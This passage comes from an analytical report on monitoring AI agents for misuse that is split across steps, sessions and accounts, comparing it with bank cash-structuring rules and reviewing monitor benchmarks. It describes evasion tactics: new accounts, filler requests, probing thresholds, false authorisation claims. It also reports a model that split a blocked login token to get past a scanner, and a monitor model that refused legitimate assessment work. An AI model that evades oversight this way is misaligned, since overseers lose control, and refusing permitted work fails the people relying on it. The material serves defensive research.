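Isak and Dressman propose judging violations by what the model has produced and what its tools have done, rather than by the user's apparent intent. They argue that apparent intent comes from the prompt, which the attacker writes, so one convincing explanation is enough to get past a monitor that relies on it. Outputs and tool actions are harder to disguise, because a page that captures passwords works the same way whatever the user said it was for. In their phishing experiment, the individual requests looked like routine web maintenance, but the results together made up a usable phishing kit.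 They would therefore have the monitor check whether a user has accumulated the components of a known attack, which experts would list in advance.

The argument is strongest when the harm is possessing something, such as a kit or a set of instructions. The user can collect the parts over months and combine them where the provider can't see, so a record of outputs may be the only evidence. The argument is weaker when the harm is an action. One email can complete a data theft, and the thief may not have collected anything beforehand that is on a list of attack components. Isak and Dressman also acknowledge that the lists cover only attacks that somebody has thought of.

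Their claim that outputs are hard to disguise needs more evidence. They tested how well detectors coped with harmless sessions and repeated messages added to a user's history, which is a different problem from detecting outputs that an attacker has deliberately disguised. The reworded summary in the office example shows that outputs can be disguised. Still, disguising an output takes more work than inventing a reason for a request, and the disguised version must remain useful to the attacker.

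The bigger problem is that a component rule would count against some innocent users. Isak and Dressman give the example of a phishing attack, which might require a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. The developer with the shop's website needs all three, so a component rule would count against them even though an evasion rule would clear them. Their experiment gives little idea of how often this would happen, because the cases other than successful attacks came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, and neither is a good sample of people who build login pages professionally.

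Isak and Dressman would keep intent as a separate signal, along with whether an instruction came from a trusted source, so that each organisation can decide how much weight to give each one. Merging everything into one score would prevent this. For example, a software company could tolerate login forms from its developers, while a company with no web team might want to be alerted to the first one.

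Cash-reporting law also treats the total and the purpose as separate evidence, and it requires more proof as the consequences become more serious. A bank must report a cash total above $10,000 even if it suspects nothing. A suspicious activity report on structuring requires a reason to suspect evasion, and a conviction requires proof of purpose. An AI provider could similarly take a closer look when it finds a complete set of components, but close an account only with evidence of purpose or of the harm itself. The worst harms may justify exceptions. For a biological weapon, a provider could reasonably withhold the last component from everyone, because missing one attacker could do far more harm than refusing many researchers.

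### An authorised security tester

A security tester is a hard case because the job is to do what an attacker would do. Suppose a company hires a firm to find out whether its staff would fall for phishing. The tester needs an imitation of the company's login page, a persuasive email and somewhere to host the page. A rule based on components cannot distinguish the tester from a criminal, who would need the same ones.

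The other rules do not reliably separate the tester from an attacker either. The tester may divide the work after several refusals to get a legitimate job done, and would then appear to break an evasion rule. The final act also looks the same as an attacker's, because the tester sends the email and records who typed in a password. The difference is that the company agreed to the test, which a reviewer cannot establish by reading the sessions.

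A tester can say that the work is authorised, but so did the operators in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. Azarafrooz simulates a bolder version, in which the attacker completes the attack, then opens another session to claim it was an authorised drill and ask for the alert to be withdrawn. The monitor cannot authenticate this message because it arrives through the same channel as everything else the attacker wrote. In the test set, dropping the alert because of this message counts as missing the attack.

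The monitor therefore needs another source of information about what is permitted. A provider could verify the testing firm outside the conversation and record the client, the systems the client has agreed to expose, and the dates. The monitor could then often use the logs to check whether an action concerns a listed system during the agreed period. The tester would be allowed to imitate the client's login page but not a bank's. Someone who stole the tester's account would gain little freedom to attack anyone other than the client.

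Such a register would also make the remaining alerts more useful. Neal made the same point about cash in 1994, when he said that reports on legitimate transactions obscure the illegitimate ones. The bill he was presenting aimed to eliminate 30 per cent of the ten million reports that banks and others then filed each year.

Registration suits firms with contracts, but a student who practises on a home network gathers the same components and has no client to confirm the arrangement. The provider could ask the student to prove control of the network, though this is harder for a few old computers at home than for a public website. Without that proof, a component rule will keep flagging the student, and someone will have to judge the case from the history.

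## Choosing whose actions to add up, and over what period

A monitor that adds up evidence has to specify whose actions to combine and how long evidence counts. The US aggregation rule for cash transactions sets both, and monitors for agents share its weaknesses.

### The rule for cash

Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank adds up each day's cash transactions across all its domestic branches, counting cash in and cash out separately. The rule applies to both the person who carries out a transaction, whom GAO calls the conductor, and the person it is for, the beneficiary.

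Suppose Ana works in a shop. In the morning she deposits $6,000 of its takings, and in the afternoon she deposits $5,000 of her own money at another branch. A colleague deposits another $4,500 for the shop. No deposit exceeds $10,000, but Ana's deposits total $11,000 and the shop's total $10,500. The bank must report both totals if it knows about them, and Ana's morning deposit counts towards each.

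FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* (2012) gives a similar example, in which a bank has the required knowledge if it is aware that one individual made two deposits totalling $11,000. It is less clear how hard the bank must look. GAO found that some banks record who conducts every cash transaction and that one large bank starts at $500, while three other large banks don't collect this information below $10,000. One of those three might never learn that Ana brought in the shop's money. The casino version of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, is more detailed. It treats a casino as knowing what its employees learn at work, including from its books and logs. An AI provider's logs contain far more than its staff will ever read, so the provider's rule should specify which logs the monitor has to search.

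The rule's threshold and one-day period were unchanged as of 13 August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000, as would a Senate bill described by The Washington Times (2025). In September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that might depend on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS. Temporary orders lower the threshold in particular areas. Certain money-services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

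### Five deposits of $9,500

A customer who deposits $9,500 on each of five successive business days never exceeds the daily threshold, although the deposits total $47,500. If the bank adds its own alert for totals above $25,000 over any five business days, it flags this customer on the third day, at $28,500. It also flags a shop that deposits $9,500 every business day because it takes in about that much and its insurance covers no more in transit. The longer period reveals the large total but doesn't distinguish the two customers, because their totals are the same.

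A patient customer can also deposit a large sum without exceeding the new limit. A limit of *L* dollars over *W* days allows an average of *L*/*W* dollars a day indefinitely, which here is $5,000. Depositing $100,000 takes two weeks under the daily rule and nearly four weeks under both limits. A longer period with a lower average slows evasion but also catches more honest businesses.

To tell the two customers apart, the bank needs to know more than the sum, such as the shop's trade, its past deposits and its insurance terms. US law lets banks use such knowledge to exempt some businesses from currency transaction reports, if they file a form once and review the customer every year. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do this because exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. An AI provider that wants its staff to clear known heavy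 users will need to make clearing them easier than dismissing the same alert every week.

### What people do near a visible threshold

If people change their behaviour to avoid a threshold, unusually many transactions should fall just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency exchanges. International standards call for exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more, although some countries require checks on everyone.

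Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, collected trades from 22 exchanges over about two months in 2020. Nershi used trades further from the threshold for checks to estimate how many to expect within 100 dollars or euros below it, or an equivalent range for yen. Exchanges that checked only larger trades had a significant excess in five of the six combinations of coin and currency. Exchanges that checked everyone and those that had no duty to check anyone had no significant excess just below 1,000. When the British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there relative to unregulated exchanges.

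The size of the effect is less certain. Nershi describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number of trades, but the formula divides the excess across the whole range by the expected number in just one of its ten narrow bands. The excess therefore appears to be about 20 to 80 per cent of the expected number for the range. The excess trades were also not necessarily all made by criminals. The check was free and customers had to pass it only once, but some people may have avoided it because they wanted privacy.

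Many bank staff told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Many law enforcement officials see a benefit in the threshold, because criminals who try to avoid one report end up causing another. An AI provider could get some of the same benefit by publishing a simple limit, such as how much an account can do before its owner must verify their identity, and then looking for groups of accounts that stop just short of it.

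### Hiding the threshold, checking at random and scoring

Banks also set their own secret thresholds. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested whether criminals had discovered two of these at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. They looked for bunching around the thresholds in about 300,000 transactions, mostly from 2019, and found none. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, and transaction sizes had not detectably changed a year later.

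This is encouraging for secret thresholds, but the test could have missed a modest leak. In simulations on the smaller of the two sets, with 50,000 transactions, it failed to detect 49 large transactions split into 106 smaller ones. It detected splitting reliably only when about five times as many transactions were split. The test also assumes that launderers stay close to the threshold to save effort. A launderer who knew the threshold and kept well below it would leave no bunching there. Jensen and colleagues also note that some bank employees have helped criminals, and such employees could leak a secret threshold.

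AI providers also have more trouble than banks keeping their thresholds secret. A bank customer who crosses a secret threshold normally hears nothing, because US banks are not allowed to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. An agent's user often gets a refusal straight away, so someone with several disposable accounts can find the limit by seeing which accounts are refused. A provider can slow this down by delaying its response to an alert, but it can't wait when a harmful action is about to happen.

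Random checks have no fixed limit for an attacker to discover. If a provider reviews 2 per cent of sessions at random, a seven-step plan with one step per session has about a 13 per cent chance of having at least one step reviewed (1 − 0.98⁷). But the reviewer will see a step that was written to look harmless. The provider would do better to select 2 per cent of users at random and read each one's whole history. The attacker then has only a 2 per cent chance of being selected, but the reviewer will see the whole plan if it is all in one account. Random checks therefore miss too many plans to be the main defence unless the provider can review a great deal of activity.

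A monitor can keep a score for each user in which evidence loses weight gradually, instead of dropping out when a fixed period ends. Suppose each suspicious step adds 0.2 to the score and the value of old evidence halves every 30 days. Seven steps on successive days bring the score to about 1.3, while the same steps at 30-day intervals never bring it above 0.4. Because evidence doesn't expire on a particular day, an attacker gains less from timing a step exactly, but can still keep the score low by spreading the steps out. Adding a permanent record of the few most serious findings would reduce that advantage, but it would also harm innocent users who had been flagged.

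### How long an agent's actions should count

The share of innocent users flagged grows quickly as the monitoring period gets longer. Suppose a component rule has three parts, such as the login form, email template and hosting instructions in the phishing example. Assume, for illustration, that an innocent user has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each part in any month, and that the chances are independent. The chance of obtaining all three in one month is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Over a year, the chance of obtaining any given part rises to about 46 per cent, so a monitor with a one-year memory would flag nearly 10 per cent of innocent users for obtaining all three.

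Real users' requests for the three parts aren't independent. A web developer needs all three for the same project, so the true monthly figure would be higher than one in 8,000 and the growth over the year less steep. Even so, the calculation shows the risk of keeping records that never expire. The detector proposed by Isak and Dressman keeps every listed component that a user has ever obtained. They argue that nobody can reliably tell whether an output is harmful when the model produces it, because that depends on what the same user obtains in later sessions. A detector that discards material early may therefore lose the parts that matter. But if it discards nothing, a long-time customer's record can only become more suspicious over time.

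A sensible period for adding up actions depends on how long the parts of a plan stay useful. Stolen passwords stop working once their owner changes them, whereas instructions for building something dangerous may stay useful for decades. A provider could therefore delete its record of a file listing after a few weeks but keep records of actions involving hazardous biology for years.

The provider could also add up related actions over a longer period than unrelated ones. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has a similar, separate rule for businesses that are paid in cash. A business adds up payments over 12 months if they belong to one transaction or to related ones. A car dealer who receives $4,000 a month for the same car must report when the total passes $10,000, but need not include the same customer's unrelated purchases. For an agent, the provider could add up actions that concern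 the same code repository, database or target company over a year, and unrelated actions over only a few days. This would protect many long-standing users from chance combinations. However, the monitor would have to recognise that two actions are related, which an attacker will try to prevent by, for example, removing the target's name.

### Whose actions to add

A monitor can miss an attack by treating one attacker as several entities, so that no total becomes large enough to notice. It can also raise a false alarm by treating many people as one entity and mistaking their combined actions for a plan that none of them had.

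| Entity | What it can connect | How an attacker escapes it | Whom it may wrongly combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Steps in one context | Starts another session | Rarely anyone |
| User ID | One account's sessions | Signs up again or borrows an account | People who share a login |
| Organisation | Accounts under one customer | Registers another organisation | Colleagues, or a reseller's customers |
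| Payment method | Accounts paid for in the same way | Uses another card or a free account | Families, or staff with a company card |
| Device or network address | Accounts used from one machine or connection | Changes machine or routes traffic elsewhere | People in one office, university or library |

Isak and Dressman add up actions by user ID. They assume that the attacker doesn't spread work over several accounts, and leave entities that are harder to escape, such as network addresses, to future work. Their assumption holds for attackers who are careless or whose accounts are hard to replace, but not for the attacker in Brown and colleagues' experiment, who can open accounts at will. Such an attacker can evade the monitor by opening a new account, just as starting a new session evades a single-session monitor.

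Adding up actions across a larger entity closes that gap but makes chance combinations far more likely. If each person again has an invented 5 per cent chance of obtaining any given part in a month, a company of 100 people has a 99.4 per cent chance that somebody obtains that part, and about a 98 per cent chance that its staff obtain all three. A monitor that applied a rule designed for individuals to whole organisations would flag almost every firm of that size. The problem is worse with resellers, because a company that builds a product on a provider's model may send the requests of thousands of strangers through one account.

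Banks have had the same problem. One large bank told GAO about currency reports with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region. Officials from two federal agencies said that large combined reports may add together unrelated transactions, which makes the money hard to trace. A reviewer would have similar difficulty with an alert about a reseller's whole account.

A provider can ask resellers to label each end user's requests with a stable code that doesn't reveal the user's name. The monitor can then add up the actions under each code. This works if the reseller is honest and checks its own users, but a dishonest reseller could issue a new code for every request. The provider should therefore also monitor the reseller's total, with a higher threshold, and look for unusual patterns, such as codes that are rarely reused.

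The cash rule suggests keeping more than one total, since it adds Ana's deposits once for her and once for the shop. The agent's user resembles the conductor, and the beneficiary is whoever ends up with the result. A provider seldom knows who that is, though tool calls sometimes give a clue. In the office example, it would be worth keeping a separate total for the outside address that received the summary. If several employees' agents had each sent it a harmless fragment, only the address's total would look unusual. The same method would flag the company's accountant, so the monitor still has to consider what the agents sent.

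Actions can also be added up by target. Isak and Dressman note that in Steinberg and Gal's experiment the harm accumulates in a codebase that the defender controls, so a reviewer can examine all the changes together, whoever requested them. In their own phishing experiment, the parts end up with the attacker, so the defender has no shared object to inspect. Adding up by target is therefore best suited to sabotage. It is also the natural choice when an agent acts against its users' wishes, because the agent's steps may be spread over many innocent people's sessions but must combine in some target to do damage. An employer or repository owner can usually do this better than the model provider, because the owner sees every change, including those made with other companies' models.

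### What banks and AI providers know about their customers

Adding up actions by any entity larger than a session depends on how hard it is to get a new identity. US banks, for example, must identify the person conducting a reportable cash transaction, have procedures to verify who their customers are, and keep checking that customers' activity makes sense. Not all of these requirements are getting stricter. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed making permanent an existing exemption from repeated checks on a company's owners when the company opens further accounts, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*.

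AI providers commonly start identifying a customer with an email address, sometimes a phone number, and a payment card if the customer pays. These show that somebody controls the inbox, phone or card, but don't establish who that person is. Some providers ask for more before giving access to particular models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began checking government identity documents for organisations that wanted to use some of its models through its API. Large business customers sign contracts, so the provider knows the company well but may know nothing about the employee using the model.

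Stronger identity checks would make new accounts harder to get, so a ban would be harder to evade. But they would not guarantee that the verified person is the one using the account. Money launderers recruit people who move money through their own bank accounts, and Jensen and colleagues note that some of these recruits don't know they are helping to launder money. An attacker could similarly rent or steal verified AI accounts. Giving older accounts more freedom, as the Treasury might do for long-standing bank customers, has the same weakness, because it makes an old account in good standing worth stealing.

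Checks also drive honest people away. In a 2021 survey by the US deposit insurer, cited by GAO, privacy was the third most common reason that people without a bank account gave for not having one. A provider might therefore ask for identity documents only above a certain level of use. But customers at the exchanges that Nershi studied kept their trades just under the level that triggered a check, and attackers could do the same with their use of an agent. A check required for specific abilities, such as scanning other people's networks, would be harder to avoid, because an attacker who needs the ability can't get around the check by using the agent less. An attacker who needs only ordinary file and email tools would still escape it.

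### When the records are gone

A monitor cannot add up actions whose records the provider has deleted. If a provider erases conversations after 30 days and an attacker carries out one step of a seven-step plan every two weeks, the stored logs never contain more than three of the steps. A better model for reading the logs would not help, and neither would a lower alert threshold if three steps look innocent.

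US rules generally require banks to keep records for five years, whereas privacy law pushes AI providers to delete theirs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to keep identifiable personal data only as long as its purpose requires, though it sets no universal time limit. A provider can defend detecting misuse as a purpose, but it would still have to explain why finding a handful of attackers requires keeping every customer's full conversations for a year. Conversations with an agent can include medical details, trade secrets and other people's emails.

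A provider could keep a short record of each session instead of the text. Isak and Dressman reduce each session to a list of yes-or-no answers about which components the user obtained. Such a list reveals less than a conversation and takes up almost no space, so a provider could justify keeping it for longer. It is still personal data if it is linked to a user. With only the list, a reviewer can't check whether the "login form" was for the user's own shop, and the provider can't search old sessions for newly described attacks. One compromise is to delete most text quickly but keep it for users whose lists are already partly filled. Innocent developers with partly filled lists would then have more of their work stored than other people.

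Some business customers have agreements that prevent the provider from storing their prompts or the model's answers. A single-session monitor can still check this traffic as it passes, but a stateful monitor has nothing to carry from one session to the next unless the agreement lets it keep at least a score or a list of components. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, but an attacker would want them too. The provider can reserve these terms for organisations whose identity it has verified, and require those organisations to do their own monitoring across sessions. An employer can often do this better than the provider because it knows which employee sent each request and which files that person was supposed to open. If the organisation itself is the attacker, however, it would be monitoring itself, and the provider's only other safeguard against a plan split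 across sessions would be the identity check it made before signing the contract.

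## Judging a plan as it unfolds within one session

If the whole plan is in one session, a monitor needs no stored records to connect the steps. It can reread the session as it grows and stop the agent before the next action.

### What to read, when to judge and what to score

Pramod and colleagues, who built a benchmark for such monitors at the University of Oxford, describe each monitor by what it reads, when it judges and what it scores. Suppose the employee in the office example had asked for all four chores in one session. A monitor that reads only the latest message would see an ordinary report going out by email. One that reads everything so far would also have the configuration file that the agent opened earlier.

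A monitor that judges after every message can flag a user's request before the agent responds. A monitor that judges only the agent's messages has to wait until the agent states what it will do, which is usually still early enough to block the action. The monitor can score how harmful the user's requests seem when taken together, or how harmful the agent's current action is. The benchmark uses scores from 1 to 10, and a monitor flags the session as soon as one score reaches its threshold.

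A monitor that rereads the whole session at every judgement reads about four times as much text when the session doubles in length. Asking it for long step-by-step reasoning adds more computation and may not help. Pramod and colleagues tested this with two models. One produced 38 to 113 times as much output and became slightly worse at separating harmful sessions from harmless ones. The other improved slightly, with a similar increase in output.

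### Judging requests or actions

For decomposed plans, a monitor's overall accuracy is about the same whether it rates requests or actions. Pramod and colleagues had Google's open model Gemma 4 read the whole session, and got an AUC of 0.960 when it rated the intent behind the requests and 0.952 when it rated the agent's actions. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful session gets a higher peak score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

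Whether a monitor rates intent or actions matters a great deal for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that rated intent fell to 0.521, while the one that rated actions reached 0.985. Every injection session in the benchmark contains a planted instruction, but the agent ignores it in the harmless ones, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text will flag both harmful and harmless sessions.

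An office agent is exposed to both attacks, so a provider that wants a single monitor should have it rate actions. The monitor can still read the requests as context. Isak and Dressman similarly advise judging outputs and actions, although here the misleading text comes from an outsider.

### The harm window

When a monitor is scored on recall, flagging a data theft counts as a detection even if the data is already gone. To measure timing as well, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens at the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

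In one of their sessions, a user tries to steal a company's financial data over 72 messages, numbered from 0, with harmless requests mixed in. The agent first looks up public information about the company, and at message 14 it drafts a deceptive email asking staff for their passwords. The window has not opened yet, because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. It opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects passwords from the replies and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it commits to sending the financial data to the attacker, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends the data.

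A first flag at message 14 is therefore early, and one at message 71 is late. This window is 44 messages long, compared with a median of 10 messages for decomposed plans.

The measure is lenient in that it treats a first flag at message 67 the same as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has already stolen passwords and broken into an account. A first flag within the window means that the monitor could still have stopped the agent from reaching its final goal, but not necessarily that it could have prevented all of the harm.

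### What the monitors caught, and when

The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic sessions. In 582 of them an agent carries out a decomposed plan, and another 582 repeat those plans with harmless requests mixed in. There are 583 harmless multi-step sessions for comparison. The rest are 2,828 prompt injection sessions and 1,644 sessions that end in a refusal. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and capped false positives for each at 10 per cent of harmless sessions, which would be a very generous limit for a busy service. With a 2 per cent cap, most of their main monitors running on Gemma had no usable threshold, because they gave too many harmless sessions top scores.

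The table shows four of the monitors on decomposed plans, all running on Gemma.

| What the monitor reads | What it scores | Recall | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole session so far | Intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Whole session so far | The agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
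| Quotes picked from the session so far | How suspicious the quotes are | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

The monitor with the highest recall, 95.6 per cent, had the worst timing of the four. Its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6 per cent of harmful sessions, compared with about half for the monitor with the best timing.

The figures under "best threshold" are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results, and a provider has to choose beforehand. When they fixed the thresholds using a separate set of 58 harmless sessions, the best monitor's score fell to 37.8 per cent and the score of the monitor that rated intent fell to 3.8 per cent. The monitor that read only one message at a time then had better timing than the one that rated actions with the whole session available.

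The high recall may not hold for plans that are divided more skilfully. A monitor with access to only one message caught 78.4 per cent of the harmful sessions, so many of the steps must have looked suspicious on their own. Pramod and colleagues took their plans from DecomposedHarm, the kind of adapted set that Kothamasu and colleagues had warned about.

### Whether an early flag is a mistake

Nearly all of the badly timed flags were early. With its threshold fixed in advance, the monitor that rated intent flagged 88.8 per cent of harmful sessions before the window opened and 1.1 per cent after it closed.

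The scoring method explains part of this. That monitor scores users' messages as well as the agent's, and it often flagged the user request that came just before the agent committed to harm. The window can open only on an agent message, so these flags received no credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on agent messages, the monitor's best result rose from 16.6 to 41 per cent, close to that of the monitor that rated actions.

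They also inspected 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's passwords, and only one was clearly a mistake. The other two were correct, because the steps were already harmful and the label had been placed too late.

The provider's rule determines whether a flag on preparation is too early. The harm window follows something close to a final-harm rule, since the labelling instructions excluded unsent drafts. Under a component rule, the deceptive draft at message 14 might already count, and stopping the agent there would protect the staff whose passwords it later took.

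But at message 14 a reviewer has only a draft, and an authorised security tester would produce the same one. The FPR limit does little to protect such testers, because Pramod and colleagues measured the rate on ordinary multi-step tasks, not on the work of professional phishing testers. A provider could respond to preparation by checking the session more often, and interrupt only when the agent is about to send something.

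Other early flags are unrelated to the plan. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 108 sessions in which a coding agent departs from its task at a marked step, and 108 in which it does the same kind of work faithfully. A monitor with 847 text patterns flagged 86.1 per cent of the harmful sessions, largely because it flagged most sessions, including 77.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Its first flag came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23 per cent of its detections fell between the first harmful step and three steps later, about what random timing would achieve.

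A language model in the same test did far better, with 95.4 per cent recall, an FPR of 5.6 per cent and 89 per cent of its detections in that short interval. These results probably differ from the Oxford results because an agent that suddenly leaves its task gives the monitor a clear moment to detect, whereas a user with a decomposed plan leads the agent towards harm gradually.

### When the agent was about to refuse

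An agent sometimes recognises a harmful plan and stops by itself. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful sessions, cut each one off where the agent first committed to harm, and ended it with a refusal instead. Any flag on these sessions is a false positive under the benchmark's definition, because the agent never does anything labelled harmful.

Monitors that rated actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these sessions on most of the models tested, at thresholds meant to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless ones. The flags came before the refusal, mostly on preparation, and almost never on the refusal itself. The monitor that rated intent flagged 82 to 99 per cent of the sessions on the nine models where it had a usable threshold, and most of those models scored the refusal message at least 8 out of 10. Such a monitor appears to treat a refusal that mentions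 fraud as confirmation that the user was attempting fraud.

Reviewers lose time on sessions in which the agent was about to stop anyway. Pramod and colleagues also warn that a deployed monitor would interrupt users or send their conversations to human reviewers when no harm was going to follow. Every user in this test was pursuing a harmful goal, so interrupting them is a lesser concern. It would be more unfair to users whom the agent refuses by mistake, such as a tester with a genuine contract, who would lose the agent's help and also come under suspicion. The test includes no such users, so the 28 to 48 per cent is not an estimate of how many innocent people a monitor would flag.

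The flags may also be more useful than the benchmark suggests. A provider with an evasion rule would want to know about a refused attempt in case the user returns with the same task split into pieces. It could keep a low-weight note of the refusal without interrupting the user or asking anyone to read the session.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Gemma wrote every agent message in the decomposed-plan sessions and made up the results of every tool call. The monitoring results in the table also came from Gemma, and its own writing might have been easier for it to judge. Pramod and colleagues therefore ran the three simplest monitors on other models too. At the most favourable thresholds, rating actions with the whole session available gave the best timing on decomposed plans for every model.

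Gemma was also given the harmful goal while writing the sessions, and sometimes made the agent act on it too soon. This seems to have had little effect on detection. When Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful sessions without giving Gemma the goal, a monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the original versions.

The timing results are less secure because they depend on where the window opens. Claude Opus 5 chose that point, and no person labelled the sessions. When a model from another company labelled 40 sessions, it chose the same message as Claude in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful sessions, and the timing figures leave those out. Differences of a few points between monitors therefore mean little, but labelling errors alone would not easily explain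 the large gap between recall and timing.

The benchmark also lacks an attacker who adapts to the monitor. In a small trial, a model reworded the agent's messages to avoid detection and succeeded in at most 5 of 40 sessions per test. The model could not change the agent's actions, but a real attacker could choose different steps.

### Longer sessions

Mixing harmless requests into the plans did little to hide them. The average harmful session grew from about 30 messages to 42, and recall fell by only one to five points across the monitors on Gemma. But these sessions are short compared with coding agent sessions, which can exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

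*Classifier context rot*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested three leading models of early 2026 as monitors. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. Actions in the middle of a session were the hardest to detect. Checking at more points helped, because a recent action is easier to find than one followed by a lot of other work. Reminders throughout the text helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Each attack took up only a short stretch of the session, so a plan spread across the whole session could be even harder to catch.

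Newer models may do better on long sessions, but a provider can't infer that from their results on short ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened artificial agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors were almost perfect on the short sessions and barely better than chance on the long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

Long sessions can also make a monitor too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models records of an agent making payments for a user. In one test, which they call structuring, the agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of one forbidden payment of $9,500. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores of harmful and harmless sessions became almost the same beyond 50,000 tokens. Some monitors gave no score. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess every structuring session shorter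 than 40,000 tokens, apparently mistaking the job for a request to help with money laundering. A provider should treat such a refusal as a missing judgement, because recording it as a low score would clear the session.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model list the relevant facts in a neutral ledger and another judge only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points in the longest sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best-timed monitor in the Oxford benchmark has a similar design, in which one step picks out quotes and another judges them. However, the ledger model had instructions tailored to each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was only told to look for suspicious behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the more specific instructions. Because the ledger's wording was neutral, the second model also sometimes failed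 to recognise structuring from a plain list of payments.

A monitor can store even less by keeping only a few facts about the session. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses past sessions of the same type to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In the office example, opening the password file would raise the estimate, and the monitor could intervene before the email is sent. The check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond per step.

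Their monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, at an FPR of 11.8 per cent. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent at an FPR of 38.2 per cent. But the type of task explains most of the monitor's success. All of the communication sessions and 80 per cent of the data-handling sessions ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of sessions with other types of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling session without reading it would have caught about 97 per cent of the violations in the full set of 357 sessions, at an FPR of about 12 per cent. The results therefore don't show that the running record adds much beyond what the type of task already predicts.

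OpenAI uses a whole-session monitor internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods and sometimes got around restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. The model split up its plan in this way while pursuing a legitimate task set by a user. OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that checks the session as it develops, pauses it when something looks wrong, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

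When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI doesn't report recall or a false positive rate, but says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If the user decides whether the agent should continue, a false alarm causes little disruption, because the user knows what the agent was supposed to do and can restart it at once. But this depends on the user being honest. A user who divided the plan would only learn from the alert which step to disguise next time, so the provider or the employer has to decide instead.

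## Keeping a record of one user across sessions

To catch a plan spread over several sessions, a provider has to store something about each user between sessions. It can keep the user's recent requests, the full log, a short list of the most suspicious fragments, or an inventory of what the user has obtained. The choice is hard because it may only become clear later that a harmless-looking request was important.

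### Recent requests

The simplest memory is the buffer of recent requests mentioned earlier, which Brown and colleagues used as a baseline in their 2025 study of covert misuse. They assumed it held about 30 requests, since 32 requests of 1,000 tokens each fill a 32,000-token context. The buffer works when a user's harmful requests are close together. But if 30 harmless requests separate each harmful request from the next, the buffer never holds more than one harmful request. Current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens, so a provider could keep a longer buffer, but an attacker could then add more harmless requests.

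Brown and colleagues' own defence keeps the 30 most suspicious requests instead of the latest 30. A small classifier scores each request as it arrives. A second model then processes the top 30 together and classifies the user as harmful or not. Filler can displace a harmful step only if the classifier scores the filler as more suspicious.

How much this helps depends on how well the second model can combine the stored evidence. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC (the chance that a harmful case outscores a harmless one) rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

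Even the better result would produce many false alarms. At 90 per cent recall, the defence had a precision of 13 to 19 per cent, so it flagged four to seven innocent users for each attacker. The paper's column labelled FPR gives one minus the precision, which is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of innocent users that a provider would flag.

The innocent users in this test were unusually hard to distinguish from attackers because they asked parts of questions from a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Leading models readily answer these questions. Precision in practice could be higher, because ordinary users would look less like attackers, or lower, because attackers would be much rarer.

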